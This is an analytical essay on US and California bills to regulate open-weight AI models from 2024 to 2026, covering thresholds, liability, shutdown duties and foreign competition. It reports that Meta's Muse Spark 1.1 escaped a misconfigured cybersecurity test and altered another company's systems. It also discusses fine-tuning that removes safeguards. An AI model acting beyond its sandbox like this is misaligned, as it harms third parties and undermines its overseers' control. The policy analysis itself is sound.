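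Zuckerberg suggested that closed developers' warnings might reflect their interest in selling access. Meta had an interest too, because after years of working under Apple's rules on the iPhone, he wanted its models to become the industry standard. But a year later he said that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

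### What SB 1047 would have required

While RAAIA had no sponsor in Congress, a state bill came close to regulating Meta's next large model. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but it could adjust the dollar figure only for inflation.

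SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to write and publish a safety protocol, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have barred release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

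The bill had its own version of the marginal-risk test. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. This partly avoided the problem with NTIA's approach, which judges each new open model against the last. A developer could not defend a dangerous release by citing an equally dangerous covered model that was already available, but it could still cite models below the bill's threshold, such as Llama 3.1.

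Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would take on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million in 2024. Anyone fine-tuning below the threshold would have no developer's duties, but the original developer would still have to consider what such people might do with its model.

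SB 1047's definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out a copy that someone altered for $200, the case that worried CAIP. The omission was probably a drafting mistake. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained the $10 million figure in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for people who fine-tune models.

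Even under the literal reading, the original developer could not have ignored cheap alterations. Its protocol had to describe in detail how testing assessed "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A disaster that the original model materially enabled also counted as a critical harm. SB 1047 would have required something close to the test that CAIP wanted from Meta, but only for models larger than Llama 3.1.

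Developers had to be able to shut down a covered model promptly. Opponents called this a kill switch and feared that no open developer could comply, but the final text limited the duty to training and to copies "controlled by" the developer. Wiener had already written in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), that the requirement would no longer apply once a developer had open-sourced the model. A separate clause covered some copies outside the developer's control by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain very large customers were using to train or run models. That clause would not have affected someone running a downloaded model at home.

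### The objections and the amendments

Jeremy Howard wrote his criticism in June, before the main amendments in August. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, he distinguished release (handing over weights and code) from deployment (running a system that uses them). He argued that a law can set standards for a deployed system because people can test it, monitor it and build in human oversight, but that a released model has no fixed behaviour to test. His example was Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 made with about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2's answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, while Dolphin's described it as a sovereign state with a disputed status. Howard concluded that developers can't release a model at all if they must first show that it is safe.

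Dolphin shows that cheap fine-tuning can remove censorship as well as safeguards. But Howard's conclusion is too broad for the bill that the legislature passed, which required reasonable care and forbade unreasonable risk. Wiener had written that developers need not reduce the risk to zero. A developer could publish a model that could not give much help with a catastrophe, even after experts altered it. Howard was right about models that could give such help. Wiener wrote in his letter that a developer who found a hazardous capability must install reasonable safeguards, and Howard pointed out that developers can install safeguards in a system but not in a set of weights. SB 1047 would therefore in practice have prevented the open release of such a model. Mowshowitz accepted this when he told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped developers, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

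Meta vice president Rob Sherman objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he wrote that it imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required developers to meet standards that did not exist. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open-sourcing. Meta's objection about standards was reasonable, since nobody had agreed on how much uplift was too much. However, Meta's report on Llama 3.1 soon showed that a developer could test for the main harms in the bill without waiting for an official benchmark.

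The AI Alliance, an industry and research group launched by Meta and IBM, called for a veto. It said the bill would burden open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and make them rely more on proprietary systems. The Alliance had ties to Meta, but others shared its concern. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer who had done the proper tests might still be liable when someone else modified the model and caused harm (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*).

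Wiener changed the bill several times in response. By July he had removed a clause covering models with "similar or greater performance" than one trained on 10^26 operations, which would have brought in more and more models as algorithms improved, and had added the $100 million minimum. Calvin's overview sets out the August changes:

- People who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could lower that figure.
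- Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance".
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- A developer would answer for a modified model only if the original had caused or materially enabled the harm.

These changes dealt well with the fear that students and small companies would need lawyers before fine-tuning a model, but they did much less for companies that publish the weights. Signatories to a coalition letter posted by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, complained on 23 August that the bill still made it too risky to open-source large models. Understanding AI had explained in July that a company's lawyers would advise against publishing because they could not be sure that a court would weigh a model's benefits against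 a single disastrous misuse. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a covered model trained from scratch, that maximum would be at least $10 million, and damages could be far higher.

The amended bill limited this risk, since only the state's attorney general could sue under it and the state would have to show that the developer had broken its duties. Still, a cautious company might have kept its largest models closed even when they were probably safe enough to publish.

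### Llama 3.1 under the two bills

SB 1047 would have imposed no requirements on Llama 3.1. The model's training compute was 38% of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and, at $100 million for that many operations, would have cost about $38 million. The table also shows how the bill would have applied to a larger successor.

| | SB 1047 | RAAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | Registration and regular tests; permits if it entered the high-concern tier |
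| A successor above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Safety protocol, tests that consider altered versions, yearly audits | Permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment |
| Who decides on release | The developer, which the state may later sue | Government officials, before release |
| A stranger's cheap fine-tune | No duties for the stranger | A new permit if the change is substantial |
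| Liability of the original developer | For failing to take reasonable care | Strict, with an exception for bona fide error |

For open weights, the most important difference between SB 1047 and RAAIA is who decides whether a model can be released. Under SB 1047, Meta could have published a successor to Llama 3.1 on its own judgement and defended that judgement if something went wrong. RAAIA would have made Meta wait for permits whose criteria were very hard for open-weight models to meet.

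### CAIP's support and the veto

CAIP supported SB 1047, although Senator Scott Wiener had considered and rejected two of CAIP's central ideas. He said in a May letter that he had turned down both a licence requirement for releasing frontier models and automatic liability for damage. CAIP did not sponsor the bill. A press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, lists the sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is easy to confuse with CAIP because their names are similar.

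On 3 September CAIP and four other groups, including the consumer advocates Public Citizen, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter urging him to sign SB 1047. CAIP's summary, *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024), said the letter rebutted the claim that the bill would hurt the open-source community. It said the kill switch would not significantly deter people from using open-source technologies, and that the bill was aimed at companies spending over $100 million on training. Both points were fair, and the bill's final text supports them, but they mainly reassure people who use open models. The summary does not answer the harder objection, which concerned Meta's liability for what strangers might do with a model after its release.

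Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was deployed in a high-risk setting. His objection was closer to Howard's preference for regulating deployment than to the complaint that the bill would end open releases.

Green-Lowe responded the next day in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024). He called the veto "a significant setback for AI safety and responsible innovation" and said that the bill came out of extensive collaboration with industry and had already been amended several times. The unsigned part of the release quoted the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had called the bill "remarkably light-touch". Green-Lowe's example of a growing danger was o1-preview, a closed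 model that he said OpenAI had admitted might be able to cause catastrophic harm. He did not discuss open weights.

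## Federal bills and the dispute over open models, late 2024 to 2026

On 19 December 2024, less than three months after Newsom's veto, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were available to people in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations. Llama 3.1 would have been below the threshold, as it was under SB 1047.

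An open release of a larger model would clearly have counted as deployment, because the bill defined "deploy" to include "releasing an open source covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Before deploying, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The office could then have opened a review, with 90 days to finish it, and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

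Unlike RAAIA, CAIP's 2024 model legislation, the bill required no permit and let a developer release a model unless the office prohibited it. The office would also measure risk against what a person could do without a covered model, a form of the marginal-risk test.

The bill suited open models poorly in three ways. It did not expressly forbid developers to release a model while the office was reviewing it, and it left timelines to later regulations. This might matter little for a hosted model, which the developer could withdraw, but prohibiting a model after its weights had been published would achieve very little. The bill also counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, however little they spent, so a student who shared a modified copy would apparently have had to run the federal evaluation first. SB 1047 had been amended to avoid this problem. Finally, the bill did not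 settle whether evaluators should test a model with its safeguards removed, the subject of CAIP's main complaint about Meta's tests of Llama 3.1.

Green-Lowe endorsed the bill the next day in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). He called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems and said it would bring "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He praised its "presumption of approval" and its 90-day deadline, but did not mention open models. He acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass in that Congress, and it expired when the session ended.

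### CAIP's paper on DeepSeek and open models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released highly capable open-weight models in December 2024 and January 2025. Some politicians wanted to respond with trade restrictions. According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned the import and export of AI models, including open ones, between the United States and China.

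CAIP opposed blanket export controls on open models in *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance*, a paper it published on 11 February 2025. Claudia Wilson of CAIP and Emmie Hine of the Yale Digital Ethics Center wrote the paper. Green-Lowe was not an author, so it is evidence of CAIP's thinking rather than his.

Wilson and Hine argued that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who used an open model. This would disrupt the many people who build specialised applications, probably do little to stop misuse by China, and do nothing about misuse at home. They also thought the marginal risk of open models was too unclear at that time to justify the disruption. If Chinese companies could already copy the abilities of closed American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), publishing an American model might add little risk from China, though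 the added risk from other users could still be significant.

They preferred that developers assess each model before releasing it openly, document the reasons for their decision and have the assessment independently checked. A developer might publish most models without conditions but ask academics for an institutional email address before giving them full access to one with chemical or biological abilities. An email check is a weak barrier, since one person with access can share the model file with others. This approach was much milder than RAAIA's scoring by government panels.

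The paper also reported that Chinese models were spreading quickly. In June 2024 developers had published eleven times as many models derived from Llama as from Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. By December Llama's lead was only 25%.

### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

Two months later CAIP replaced RAAIA with the Responsible AI Act (RAIA). The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced on 29 April that the bill would require independent auditors to confirm that a frontier system had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. In a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Green-Lowe called the new version more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

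CAIP's announcement does not mention open weights. How RAIA would have treated them depends on whether publishing a model counted as deploying it, and on whether auditors had to assess altered copies. Green-Lowe probably wanted the rules to cover publication, since he complained in his post that the law required no safety testing of an AI before "deploying it or publishing its source code". If the rules did cover it, auditors would have faced the same difficulty as RAAIA's panels, because a developer cannot guarantee safeguards that other people can remove.

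The liability rules would also have affected open developers. Green-Lowe wrote that developers, makers of plug-ins and users who all contributed to a catastrophe would be jointly and severally liable, as they would have been under RAAIA. However, private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages, which would have ruled out most lawsuits over open models.

### Which open models RAIA would have exempted

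RAIA exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. At the 2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, that sum would buy:

($1 billion ÷ $100 million) × 10^26 = 10^27 FLOP

This is about 26 times the compute Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model and about 1,200 times what it used for the largest Llama 2. At the same price per unit of compute, the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $38 million to train, or 4% of the threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Even if the full cost was ten times that, V3 would have been far below the threshold.

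| | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate cost of training | $38 million | $5.6 million for the final run |
| CAIP's 2023 cost criterion, $10 million | Over | Under |
| CAIP's 2023 test criterion, 70% on MMLU | Over | Over |
| RAIA's threshold, $1 billion | Under | Under |

These results assume the exemption applied to each model separately. The announcement refers to developers who spend less than $1 billion, which could also mean a company's total spending on training. On that reading, Meta might have needed a permit for a fairly cheap model while a smaller company did not. Green-Lowe wrote of audits for "billion-dollar AI models", which suggests he meant the cost of a single model.

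CAIP had moved a long way from its 2023 proposal. Its cost threshold was a hundred times higher, and it no longer wanted to regulate every model slightly better than the best open one. It seems to have changed its position partly for political reasons. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP's policies were "already as intense as we can make them" while still getting a hearing in Congress. He also wrote that most AI models do not significantly increase the risks that worried him most, which were bioweapons, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and a gradual loss of human power.

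But the Center for AI Policy also described RAIA as something like the minimum needed to give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival". That description is hard to reconcile with a threshold based only on spending. DeepSeek had just shown that a company could get close to the leading models for far less than $1 billion, and a cheap model with dangerous abilities would have needed neither an audit nor a permit.

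### CAIP's closure

CAIP had little time to promote the new bill. Green-Lowe wrote in May that it had about $150,000 in reserve and needed about $133,000 a month to keep its ten-person team. Its funding had fallen by more than half in 2025, and several large donors had turned the group down without giving specific criticisms of its work. By his count, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* then reported that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

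The appeal was the first of six planned posts in which Green-Lowe meant to argue that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research. In the appeal, he called the Romney bill narrow because it dealt with weapons of mass destruction but not with AI that acts against human values or upsets the global balance of power. He also denied advocating a pause in AI development. He wanted the government to know who owned the chips and data centres so that it could impose a pause quickly if it ever decided to.

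That plan could stop new training runs in large data centres, but it would do little about models that developers had already published.

### The dispute in 2026

Open models were central to the debate again by July 2026, after some Trump administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) described these suggestions as retaliation for alleged distillation from American systems.

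Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they opposed "premature restrictions" and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

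This is close to the position federal regulators took in 2024, and CAIP's objection that a release cannot be undone still applies. But the companies argued mainly against prohibition, and little in the letter rules out mandatory testing before release.

Meta returned to open releases soon afterwards. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop, and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and said the government should instead remove obstacles facing American ones.

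CEPA's *AI Confusion* reported that the administration had by then set up a voluntary review giving the authorities access to frontier models 30 days before release. MacCarthy wrote that the programme apparently excluded open-weight models, and argued that it should cover them, using Meta as an example. An outside company had set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the same tests just because Meta intended to publish its weights.

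He is right about that. Such an accident can happen with any model, and the developer of an open one has fewer ways to correct a fault after release. He is less convincing on the objection that users can strip out an open model's safeguards. He replied that fine-tuning or distillation can also remove the safeguards of closed models. But a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can watch for abuse and close an account, which nobody can do for a model file on a private computer. It would be better to test open models with their safeguards removed, as CAIP had asked in 2024.

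### Foreign releases

The most common objection to any American limit is that foreign developers will keep releasing open models. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, noted that the companies releasing open models near the frontier, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and France's Mistral, are mostly beyond the US government's control. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the July letter. Michael Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, argued that restricting American developers would leave foreign models just as available, and that a licensing regime would in effect close all models. He thought Congress should strengthen controls on laboratories, materials and synthetic DNA instead.

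Green-Lowe would have agreed with part of this. He wrote that CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to fund customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA, but he saw such controls as an addition to rules on models. He argued that much of China's progress came from reverse engineering and following America's lead, so better security at American companies would slow China more than audits would slow the United States. He also thought it very unlikely that a reckless project would produce an AI loyal to its makers, or that a three-week delay for testing would let China overtake the United States.

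This is a reasonable defence of audits for closed models, but it has an awkward implication for open models that he did not discuss. Publishing the weights of a leading American model gives Chinese developers the finished product, so if following America's lead matters as much as he thought, his argument is also a reason to restrict American open releases. The argument also does not address dangerous models that Chinese companies develop and publish themselves.

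MacCarthy tried to answer that problem by arguing that most people get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. The largest models do need such servers. Krikorian gives the size of Moonshot's latest Kimi model as 2.8 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 5.6 terabytes. Even compressed several times over, the file would be far too big for an ordinary computer. A ban would therefore greatly inconvenience casual users, but MacCarthy accepted that it would do much less to stop a foreign government or a criminal group with servers abroad. For those cases he proposed cooperation with China. He thought the United States would have more leverage in such talks if every model, foreign or domestic, had to pass a safety review to enter the American market.

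Chips are another possible source of leverage. Tim Fist told Congress that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia hardware and that its founder had called the embargo on advanced chips its main problem. Export controls might delay the most powerful Chinese models, but no one can recall those already published. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warned that open models reduce the computing power needed to put AI to use, so China might gain an advantage in manufacturing even if controls on training succeed.

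The foreign-competition objection is strongest when a Chinese model of similar ability is already available. Blocking the American model then hurts its developer and users a lot and protects almost nobody. If the American model is well ahead, delaying its release could give governments and companies time to prepare. CEPA judged Kimi K3 to be not far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at half the cost, which suggests that any time gained would be short.

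### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. PolicyRisk lists the bill as H.R. 9925. Like the Romney bill, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it relies mainly on disclosure and audits and does not require a permit.

An open release counts as deployment under the Act, which defines the term as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on its risk assessments before or at release. The Act also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. If Muse Spark 1.2 is above the compute threshold, Meta would therefore have to publish a new report when it released the weights, even if it had already reported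 on the closed version.

Further duties depend on the developer's size. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its precautions were adequate. A university that trained a frontier model would only have to meet the basic reporting duties. The security requirements apply to "nonpublic" weights, so they would not prevent a developer from publishing a model.

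| | Romney bill, 2024 | RAIA, 2025 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | $1 billion spent on training | 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies |
| Before release | Federal evaluation and notice | Independent audit and permit | Published report |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, after a review | Yes, by refusing a permit | Only in an emergency |

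The Act takes a stricter approach to marginal risk than SB 1047 did. It excludes harm from information that people could get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, so a developer could not claim the exclusion by pointing to an equally dangerous open model. Another clause may weaken this limit, because it counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". A company could argue that any help a published model provides is already public.

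California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require disclosures from frontier developers. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*. The FRONTIER Act would replace such state rules with a national standard, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

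The Act's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. The order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. The government could make Meta take down a dangerous model, but most people who already had a copy could apparently go on using it.
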